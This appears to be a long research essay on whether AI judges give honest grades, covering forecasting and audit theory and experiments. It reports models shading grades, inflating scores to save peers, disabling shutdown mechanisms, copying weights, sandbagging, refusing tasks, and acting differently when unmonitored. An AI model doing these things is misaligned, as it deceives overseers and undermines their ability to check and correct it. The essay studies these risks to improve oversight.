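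It would help to look at which grades are wrong as well as how many. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes a bad adviser who always pushes in the same direction. Suppose half of all submitted work is good, a judge's own impression is right 97% of the time, and people think there is a 10% chance that the judge is biased and passes everything. If the judge has no future reputation to protect, a "fail" is right 97% of the time and a "pass" only about 88% of the time, so a grade that goes against the judge's suspected interest deserves more trust.

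Morris's main result implies that good aims do not guarantee honest grades, at least for a judge that thinks about its reputation. The good adviser in his model wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, including good decisions in later rounds, so it wants to keep its influence. Because biased advisers pass more work, every "pass" lowers the adviser's reputation, even one that turns out to be correct. A well-meaning judge may then fail work it believes is good to keep its influence. If it cares enough about later decisions, its grades carry no information in equilibrium.

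### Passing a forecasting test without knowledge

Developers often test a judge's stated confidence as well as its verdicts. Theorists have studied how well someone who knows nothing could do on such tests, with surprising results.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature. Each day the forecaster gives a chance of rain, and at the end a tester checks whether the forecasts were calibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be badly miscalibrated, because Nature could make it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who may randomise can get as close to perfect calibration as he likes on any sequence of weather. He checks where his past forecasts were too high or too low, and randomises between neighbouring values whose errors cancel. He has to see each day's weather before making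 the next forecast, but he doesn't need to know any meteorology.

A cleverer test does not necessarily help. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that if a test reliably passes forecasters who report the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it, whatever outcomes occur. If he were told which random process Nature was using, he could pass by reporting its probabilities. A minimax theorem says that the order of moves in such games doesn't matter if players can randomise, so some randomised strategy lets him pass without being told.

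That conclusion depends on requiring the test to pass every true expert, whatever process produces the data. Pomatto (2021) describes a true expert as someone who knows that process and is willing to report it. The comparison doesn't cover a strategic judge, which may know the answer but be unwilling to report it.

Other assumptions give the tester more power. Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, ask the forecaster to commit in advance to a complete theory of the process. The theory picks out a set of possible histories that is "small" in a technical sense. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomises, he is sure to fail on uncountably many histories. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that tests that defeat ignorant forecasters must use predictions about data that nobody has observed at the time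 of rejection, which day-by-day forecasts don't supply.

Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could fool only by solving computationally hard problems. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, show that when one of two forecasters knows the true process, a simple test of their relative records can identify the informed one in a fixed, finite time. But if both know the truth and one is saving a lie for later, the test can't tell them apart, because their records so far will look alike.

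These results threaten calibration much more than accuracy. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain why with two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% and 0% on alternate days, and is always right. The other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first is any use. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, separates them. It is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. It splits into two parts:

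Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from what happened on the days when the forecaster used it. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes were on those days. Lower is better for both. A forecaster can get a calibration score of 0 without being able to tell the days apart, but needs to do so to lower the refinement score. The earlier judge that rated all 100 answers "70% likely correct" has a calibration score of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. A judge that gave the 30 bad answers a 0% chance of being correct and the other 70 a 100% chance would have a Brier score of 0.

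So an ignorant judge can't use the theorems to get 97% of an answer key right. The theorems also assume that the forecaster sees outcomes as it goes along, while a judge on a validation set normally sees none of the correct grades. High accuracy remains good evidence of knowledge, but a poor Brier score doesn't show whether a judge is ignorant or hiding what it knows.

A developer can even calibrate a judge's grades without changing the judge. Foster and Hart give a method that replaces each forecast with the past frequency of the outcome when the forecaster gave that number. If a judge's "90% confident" grades have been right 75% of the time, a developer can read the next "90%" as 75%. Over time this lowers the Brier score by at least as much as the judge's miscalibration had raised it, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of cases grows. This is worth doing, but the improved calibration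 then reflects the developer's correction more than the judge's honesty.

A different scoring rule would not fix the calibration test. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that forecasts which become calibrated by the usual squared-error measure also become calibrated under every bounded "proper" rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. They also show that calibration is still useful to people making decisions, because someone who acts on calibrated forecasts could not have done much better on average by responding differently to the same forecasts.

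### Getting the truth with few checks

If checks take a lot of resources, we need to know how few would make honesty the best policy. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, imagine a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some students in class. They require that telling the truth always be a student's best choice, that honest students never lose by it, and that penalties stay below a limit.

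In their scheme, anyone who reports a score at or below a floor γ receives γ without a check. Someone who reports a higher score t faces a retest with probability

(t − γ) / (t + ξ)

where ξ is the largest penalty. A student who passes the retest keeps the reported score, and one who fails it gets −ξ. The formula makes a liar's expected score exactly γ, which every student can have by being honest. With no floor, a top score of 1 and a penalty of 20, the chance of a retest is 1/21, the same 4.8% as before. Raising the floor to 0.5 halves it to 2.4%, at the price of giving weak students more than they earned. If the only penalty is a score of zero and there is no floor, the teacher has to retest everyone who reports more than zero.

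Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme that meets their requirements does better than theirs on both the number of checks and the generosity of the grades. The proof assumes that a retest reveals a student's true ability. For noisy retests, Meir and colleagues can still build truthful schemes, but they no longer show that these are the best possible. Noisy retests raise the problem of honest mistakes again, and they would be the normal case for an AI judge.

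The formula requires a positive chance of a check on every report above the floor, so a case that can't be checked can get only the floor. For a judge, this would mean giving its approval in such cases no more weight than a judge could get without any evidence.

It helps an evaluator to have some information of its own, even when that information falls well short of an answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models an evaluator who must pick one of two speakers, an expert who knows a fact and a quack who knows nothing. Each speaker only wants to be picked. The leading application is a person comparing two chatbots. In the basic model, the fact is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the evaluator has a rough idea of it.

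In the best equilibrium for the evaluator, the expert tells the truth and the quack's answers have the same overall distribution as the expert's. The evaluator therefore can't tell the two apart from a list of answers alone, but only the expert's answers depend on the facts. If one answer conflicts with what the evaluator knows, the other speaker must be the expert. If neither does, the evaluator favours the more extreme answer, which removes the quack's incentive to give moderate answers because they are safer.

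This works better the more the evaluator knows. If her estimate is always within 0.1 of the truth, a quack's answer passes the comparison about 10% of the time, and she picks the expert about 95% of the time. If her estimate can be off by as much as 1, the quack's answer passes two times in three, and she picks the expert only two times in three. An evaluator with no information would be guessing. Many uncheckable cases probably lie between these extremes, because people who cannot grade a whole safety argument may still know facts that a bad grade would contradict.

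### Would a judge have a motive at all?

In the economic models, advisers have stable aims, enough foresight to give up present gains for later ones, and a stake in what the listener does. An AI judge may have none of these, which is a serious objection to the whole line of argument.

In most grading, the judge has no obvious stake in the result. A judge that marks a stranger's spreadsheet gains nothing from a false pass, so the gain set at 1 in the audit arithmetic is 0. A motive is easier to imagine when a grade affects the model itself, such as a verdict on whether to replace it, or affects something its training has led it to favour. The next section covers experiments on whether current models shade their grades in such cases. The stake can be an ordinary one, since in Hörner and Onuchic's model wanting to be chosen is enough to make a quack bluff.

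An AI judge is also less certain to have stable aims than a person is. Developers often run a judge afresh on each item, with no memory of its earlier grades, so it cannot track its reputation as Sobel's enemy does. It could still follow a fixed rule, such as grading honestly unless the stakes are high and a check is unlikely. But every run would have to apply that rule towards the same end. If one run were too lenient and the next too severe, their errors would partly cancel, and some would probably show up on checkable cases.

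A strategic judge is easier to catch if it is short-sighted. In Arghal and colleagues' model, a sufficiently short-sighted agent does best by overstating its confidence immediately, and a judge that did this would be less accurate on the cases people checked. When they put a language model in the agent's role, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and it underestimated how secure its reputation was. A judge that didn't care about being retired would also have no reason to be careful on a validation set.

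A judge can therefore defeat validation only if it has a stake, steady aims, patience and some concern for its future influence. That combination may well be rare, and anyone who thinks so should start with a lower probability than the 10% used earlier.

Training can also produce similar behaviour without the judge planning it. Suppose people reward a judge for grades they like and penalise only the mistakes they find. Training would then strengthen accurate grades where people can check them and agreeable grades where they can't.

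## Do current models change their grades when something is at stake?

If a judge picks its grades for their consequences, its grades should change when it learns what those consequences are. Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested this in *Context Over Content* (2026) by keeping the graded work fixed and changing only what they told the judge. They collected 1,520 responses to harmful-request prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard and ordinary questions from MT-Bench. The responses were split equally between clearly acceptable, refusal, overtly harmful and borderline. One borderline response explains which household chemicals give off toxic vapour when mixed, but doesn't warn the reader not to mix them.

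The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, all open-weight models well behind today's best. Each judge marked every response safe or unsafe four times, once with no information about consequences and once with each of three short notes added to its instructions, for a total of 18,240 verdicts. One note said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently withdrawn, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

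Gupta and colleagues emphasise a result from the R1-trained judge, which marked 33.1% of HarmBench's borderline responses unsafe without a note and 23.3% with the note about deployment, or about 15 fewer out of 150. The abstract instead links this drop to threats of retraining or withdrawal. DeepSeek-V3's figure for MT-Bench's borderline responses fell further under the deployment note, from 73.8% to 61.3%.

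Most shifts were much smaller. Averaging the published results over the three judges and three notes gives these changes in the share of responses marked unsafe, in percentage points:

| Response | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly acceptable | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Borderline | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Refusal | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Overtly harmful | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The judges changed their grades most on borderline responses, where a false grade would be hardest to prove. A strategic judge would do this, but so would an honest judge that was unsure about those responses and easily swayed. The judges also changed their grades on some clear cases. Qwen marked 96% of HarmBench's overtly harmful responses as unsafe when given no note, and 92% when told that low scores would lead to withdrawal. A careful strategic judge would have avoided those errors because they are easy to spot.

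### How solid is the shift?

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and note showed leniency. Their count includes combinations where nothing changed. In their detailed results, 46 combinations became more lenient, 10 stayed the same and 16 became stricter.

These combinations are also not fully independent, because all three notes are compared with the same no-note verdicts. If a judge happened to be strict in the no-note run, all three notes will seem to make it more lenient. Averaging the notes leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 moved towards leniency, 5 moved towards strictness and 2 didn't move. If the 24 were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided towards leniency less than 1% of the time. So the shift is probably real, but it averages only about 1.6 points, and most of it comes from HarmBench.

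Wording alone could produce a shift of that size. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 twice as a judge with identical instructions. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by about one point. The overall score fell by 4.09 points when Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, none of which concerned stakes. Besides stating a consequence, each of Gupta and colleagues' notes began by announcing important context, and two described the grading as a safety programme or audit. A fourth note, equally serious in tone but with no consequence, would have shown how much of the shift came from the consequences.

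The shifts do not fit a judge that is trying to protect other models. Such a judge should be most lenient when a model faces permanent withdrawal. Across HarmBench and WildGuard, threatening withdrawal moved verdicts by an average of 1.3 points, while threatening retraining moved them by 2.2. The judges also became harsher towards refusals on MT-Bench, where refusing an ordinary question is unhelpful. DeepSeek-V3 marked 55.0% of those refusals unsafe without a note and 66.3% under the threat of withdrawal. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the shifts come from a habit of avoiding conflict, learned in training, more than from reasoning about consequences.

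The R1-trained judge writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 verdicts and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But they searched for a fixed list of words and phrases, which could miss a paraphrase. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero is a reason to check whether the search worked. The detailed results also cover only 3,460 of the verdicts.

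Even if the count is right, it is weak evidence about motive. A strategic judge might leave out the note on purpose, but an honest judge swayed by the wording might also fail to mention it because the note played no part in its explicit reasoning.

A developer could easily miss a shift like this. Suppose that 50 of the 500 items in a validation set are borderline, and that a note about consequences makes the judge pass an additional 6% of them. Only three verdicts on those items would change, and the developer won't see even those if they validate the judge without the note and then use it with the note. A simple precaution is to leave consequences out of the judge's instructions, or at least to validate the judge with the same instructions it will have in use.

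### Grading a colleague that may be shut down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from a team at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, gives the judge a more personal stake. The team tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the grading scenarios, the judge works for a fictional company and evaluates another AI agent whose performance is too poor to survive the review. The judge has no instruction to protect the agent.

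The supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up. The judge first reads a summary of its history with the other agent, the "peer", over 47 rounds of games that reward cooperation. The peer's trust score is 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the version. The judge then scores 20 of the peer's answers. Company policy is to shut down any agent whose average falls below a threshold, and an accurate evaluation would put the peer below it.

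Song's team counts how often the judge raises the peer's score above the threshold when the policy mentions a shutdown, then subtracts how often it does so when the policy doesn't. This correction is sensible because some judges would get the score wrong anyway. If a judge raised the peer's score above the threshold in 30 of 100 runs with the shutdown policy and in 10 of 100 without it, the team would report an inflation rate of 20 points.

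All eight models protected peers in some way, and more strongly when the peer had been cooperative. The most striking figures concern actions other than grading. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model, to another server in up to 97% of trials. Models won't necessarily falsify scores as often as they take these actions.

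Some of the answers are much easier to check than others. In one version, the judge marks answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the peer needs an average of 80% to survive. In another, the judge scores the creativity and diversity of lists of ten words associated with a keyword, against a threshold of 80 or 90. To pass a failing peer in the first version, the judge must mark wrong answers as correct, which anyone with an answer key could discover. In the second, it could raise a 78 to an 81 without making a provable error.

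A strategic judge that feared discovery would inflate creativity scores more often than factual ones, because creativity is harder to check. But creativity scores are also vaguer, so an honest judge inclined to give the benefit of the doubt would have more room to do so. The peer may also be further below the threshold on one set than on the other, so a fair comparison would need peers that fall equally far short on both.

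There is evidence that at least one model falsified grades that people could check. Song's team gave the models a reasoning scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro used it to invent elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers correct, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. This recorded reasoning is much better evidence of shading than a small change in average verdicts, because it includes both the correct grade and the judge's reason for departing from it. But an ordinary answer key would have caught the false marks, so these judges were less careful than the strategic judge that defeats validation.

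### Grading with and without monitoring

Song's team also tested whether judges behave differently when told they are being monitored. In the monitored version, the team tells the judge that the company will review its decisions and will retrain or replace evaluators that break policy or grade inaccurately. In the unmonitored version, the team tells the judge that the company is not monitoring the evaluation. The judge must then score the peer and shut it down if the score is below the threshold.

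In the earlier audit arithmetic, this raises the chance of a check from roughly zero to nearly one and adds a penalty. A strategic judge should respond strongly, and much more so than a judge that spares its peer out of kindness whatever the risk to itself.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes complied only when they expected monitoring. Kahn describes cases in which a judge pretended to grade accurately under monitoring, then altered scores or secretly saved the peer's weights when it thought nobody was watching. The team mainly measures this behaviour by how much more often the judge fails to carry out the shutdown when unmonitored, and calculates the gap in inflated scores separately. A large gap on the main measure could therefore come from judges that graded the peer correctly but didn't shut it down. That would be serious, but it would not make their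 grades dishonest.

Besides mentioning a possible check, the monitored instructions differ from the unmonitored ones by explicitly warning the judge that it must grade accurately. A judge that simply follows prominent instructions would grade more accurately after reading that warning. To isolate the effect of monitoring, both versions should contain the same warning and differ only in whether they say the grades may be checked.

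### An independent replication

An independent group re-ran the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. In most scenarios, the models again protected trusted peers more than distrusted ones. The size of the effect was within 10 percentage points of the original figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 for Gemini 3 Flash. The original team also got different results from those it had published when it re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, but outsiders cannot check this. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

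The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The samples were small, so a moderate difference is still possible. But the result makes special loyalty to other AI systems an unlikely explanation, and a general reluctance to harm a colleague fits better.

In the replication's other tests, more capable models did not consistently scheme more. Among five sizes of Qwen3.5, larger models generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning increased this behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model tested at successive stages of training, the gap between unmonitored and monitored behaviour grew from 0.7 points after the first stage to 5.0 after the last, while the total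 rate of misbehaviour barely changed.

When Kimi K2.5 did protect a peer, its reasoning usually showed that it knew it was going against its instructions. An AI classifier found that the model both acknowledged the conflict and justified its behavior in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved. Those transcripts were about copying weights, so they don't establish how openly a judge would reason about a false grade. But they suggest that reading a model's reasoning can sometimes reveal the motive that Gupta and colleagues' keyword search did not find.

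### What kind of motive?

Song told Kahn that her team does not know why models protect their peers. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns copied from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real preference for preserving other models. Models treat humans similarly, which favours the overly broad idea of harm, but role-play could also produce this behaviour, since people in stories often cover for a colleague.

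The scenarios may also encourage this behaviour. Kahn cites Google DeepMind research that found models rarely schemed to save themselves once prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goals. Song answered that her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the prompts did tell the model to develop a plan and keep working until it had nothing left to do, and they stated that it needed no permission to complete the task. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* includes a version without that passage, which is the right control for its effect.

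Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Such a refusal may inconvenience a developer, but it isn't dishonest, because the developer can see it and give the job to another judge. A judge that silently raises a 70 to an 81 may have the same concern for its peer, but it leaves the developer with a false score and no reason to check it.

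Models also respond very differently to a threatened shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models and found that some overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle and some fully complied. Merely mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of protecting itself from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. These results concern shutdown decisions, not ordinary grades, but they are a good reason to test each judge in the situation where it will be used.

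A judge that inflates a grade out of kindness is still dishonest, but its motive affects where people should expect false grades. It may inflate only the few grades that could lead to a shutdown. These include grades used to decide whether to replace an AI system, and developers would most want to get those decisions right.

### When judges grade their own work

A judge may also have a stake in its own work. Researchers have found many judges that favour their own answers, a tendency they call self-preference. Simply counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure this, because a strong model's answer may be the better one.

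Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove that difference in quality. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10. If two answers scored within 0.25 of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. The measure of bias was

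self-preference = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (same share for an answer by another model, when none of the answers is the judge's own)

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a comparison figure of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3% of the time, below its comparison figure of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, hardly ever gave the same verdict in both orders, so its near-zero score is not evidence of fairness.

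Yang and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of answers with an obvious difference in quality, at least 2.5 points. They call a judge "Machiavellian" if it picks the better answer in at least 80% of those pairs but favours its own work by more than 8 points when quality is equal. Such a judge could pass a validation set made of clear cases and still be biased on close ones. The name suggests scheming, which the experiment doesn't test for. Nine models marked themselves down, and it is hard to see what self-serving aim would explain that.

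A more ordinary explanation is that a model that likes detailed answers with headings will tend both to write them and to prefer them when judging. Subtracting the comparison figure can't fully remove such preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The comparison averages over many answers by other models, only some of which have the favoured style, so the preference largely cancels out there. It still raises the judge's scores for its own answers, which nearly always have that style. The pairs may also not be exactly equal in quality, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, though the main findings held under stricter and looser definitions of equal quality.

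A judge can honestly prefer its own style if it believes that style is better. Other studies support this kind of explanation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style and the data used in later training both affect self-preference, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. But recognising its own work may also matter, since *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

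Telling a judge which answer is its own helps to separate taste from deliberate favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. Deliberate favouritism should be easier when the answers are labelled, so the result counts against that explanation. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels can bias judges in either direction.

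Self-preference also creates a problem for validation, regardless of motive. Researchers gave models code to check, with a prompt that presented it as the model's own work. One monitor separated correct from incorrect code with an AUROC of 0.99 when another model had actually written the code, but 0.89 when the monitor had written it. A developer who validated the monitor on a fixed collection of other models' code would have seen only the higher figure.

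### Strategy, kindness or wording?

These experiments leave three possible explanations for a shaded grade. The judge may be choosing grades strategically, it may have learned to avoid harming others, or it may be reacting to words in its instructions without pursuing a goal. The table shows what each explanation predicts for four changes to an experiment.

| Change to the experiment | Strategy | Learned kindness | Sensitivity to wording |
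|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the chance of a check, with the stakes unchanged | More shading | Little change | No consistent change |
| Tell the judge that a false pass would hurt patients | Depends on its aims | Less shading, or stricter grades | Unpredictable |
| Describe the same consequence in different words | Little change | Little change | Shading may appear or vanish |
| Replace the consequence with an equally dramatic but irrelevant note | No shading | No shading | Shading may remain |

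Gupta and colleagues' results look most like sensitivity to wording, because the shift was small, varied between benchmarks and didn't grow with the severity of the threat. In the peer experiments, learned kindness explains a good deal, particularly the equal concern for human employees and Claude Haiku 4.5's open refusals. It doesn't easily explain why some judges behaved well only when monitored, and that behavior is the best evidence of strategy in any of these studies. Self-preference mostly looks like taste or familiarity, which need not involve a false grade.

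The explanations can also be true together. A judge might first learn to be kind, then learn to hide that kindness where people punish leniency. It would then shade its grades out of kindness but choose strategically when to do so.

Varying the stated chance of a check would test for strategic grading better than announcing only that monitoring is on or off. Researchers could give the same judge the same work, stakes and warning, and change only whether it is told that people will check 1%, 5%, 20% or 80% of its grades. A judge that was weighing the risk should distort its grades less as the percentage rises, and might stop abruptly once the risk of being caught outweighed the benefit of lying, whereas one that was reacting only to the mention of monitoring would have no reason to treat 5% very differently from 20%.

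## Could a judge do worse only on the cases nobody can check?

Some of the judges that protected a peer did it by marking wrong answers correct, which anyone with an answer key could have caught. To keep a clean validation record, a judge would have to recognise which cases people can check, grade worse only on the others, and leave no sign that it was doing so on purpose. Researchers have studied something close to each of these abilities, but mostly in models that take tests rather than in models that grade.

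### Recognising the checkable cases

Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked whether each came from a test or real use. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models each did better than their predecessors.

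A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, come closer to measuring whether it does. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks set by its own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo Research's scenarios, designed to tempt a model into deception, the figure for Astra was 41.1%, and 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

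Models' written reasoning probably understates their awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models do not always put this awareness into words, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read this activity, and an AI judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects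 that Anthropic doesn't report which way those choices changed, or by how much. The scores also come from an AI judge, and there is no answer key to check them against.

How much awareness of being tested changes behaviour seems to vary by model. Apollo could not rule out that it explained some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested newer models on a task that tempts them to cheat, and added one line telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment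 and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Knowing that it is being tested is different from knowing whether people can verify a particular grade. A judge might be sure that it is in a test but have no idea whether the testers have an answer to item 212. It might also mistake a disguised validation set for ordinary work and still see that half the items are arithmetic problems, which people can check. To do worse only on the uncheckable cases, a judge needs to know whether people can check its grade on each item, and in none of these studies was a model asked about that.

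The two abilities probably overlap. Many of the test transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* are short questions and answers, while the real agent transcripts are mostly coding sessions, so some of the models' success may have come from noticing that a question had a definite answer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the precise purpose of an alignment test, which would also help it guess what the testers will check. It is easy to tell that a sum can be checked and a safety argument can't, but many items are less clear. A reviewer's remark that a program is badly designed may be a matter of taste, or it may be something a quick test could confirm.

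### Underperforming on chosen cases

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early experiment, run by van der Weij and colleagues in 2024, in which a model was told to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might reveal dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under control instructions. It failed selectively, working out for itself which questions were dangerous, but it was following instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment in which researchers asked models to hit chosen accuracies on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to sandbag.

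Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained password-locked models, which do well only when the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They fine-tuned each model on two sets of answers to the same kind of problem, with weak answers for plain prompts and strong answers for prompts containing the password. With the password, they could show that the ability was still there, then test whether someone without the password could bring it out.

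Fine-tuning could usually recover the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

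The exceptions matter more for judges. One task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, is close to what a judge does. Fine-tuning on reference explanations never brought the models back to the level they reached with the password. Only samples from the strong model they had been trained to imitate did that, and a real developer wouldn't have those. Training on demonstrations that were often wrong also failed to restore full performance, however many there were. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could recognise a correct answer, reinforcement learning often worked, though it failed if the locked model hardly ever produced a good answer to reward. Training on subjects that had never been locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones.

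That last result applies to a judge that skews its grades only on uncheckable cases. The checkable cases correspond to the unlocked subjects. The judge already grades them as well as it can, so training on them would not correct anything.

Current models can sandbag without special training. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also sandbagged on those questions when told to, but not on a set of programming tasks.

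Some models have also deliberately underperformed without being told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a study in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It did worse than it otherwise would have and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Nobody had trained GPT-5 to do this, but Apollo Research also found that goals stated in the instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was.

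The case closest to grading comes from Apollo's tests of Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra's job included labelling data. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs whose instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. This pattern looks more like misplaced concern for other models than a plan to deceive people. The falsification was rare, but labels are the kind of output a judge produces, and no prompt had asked Astra to falsify them.

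In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. Otherwise, they couldn't have shown that the models were underperforming. Whether the models underperformed depended on the topic, their instructions or what was at stake. None of the experiments tested whether it would also depend on whether people could check the answer.

### Who can catch a sandbagger?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and the tasks on which they underperformed. It could read every transcript, change every prompt, inspect the models' internal activity and compare each model with a small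 one that it knew to be honest. It didn't know how the red team had trained the models or how many were sandbagging.

In the first phase of the game, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each honest model.

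| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
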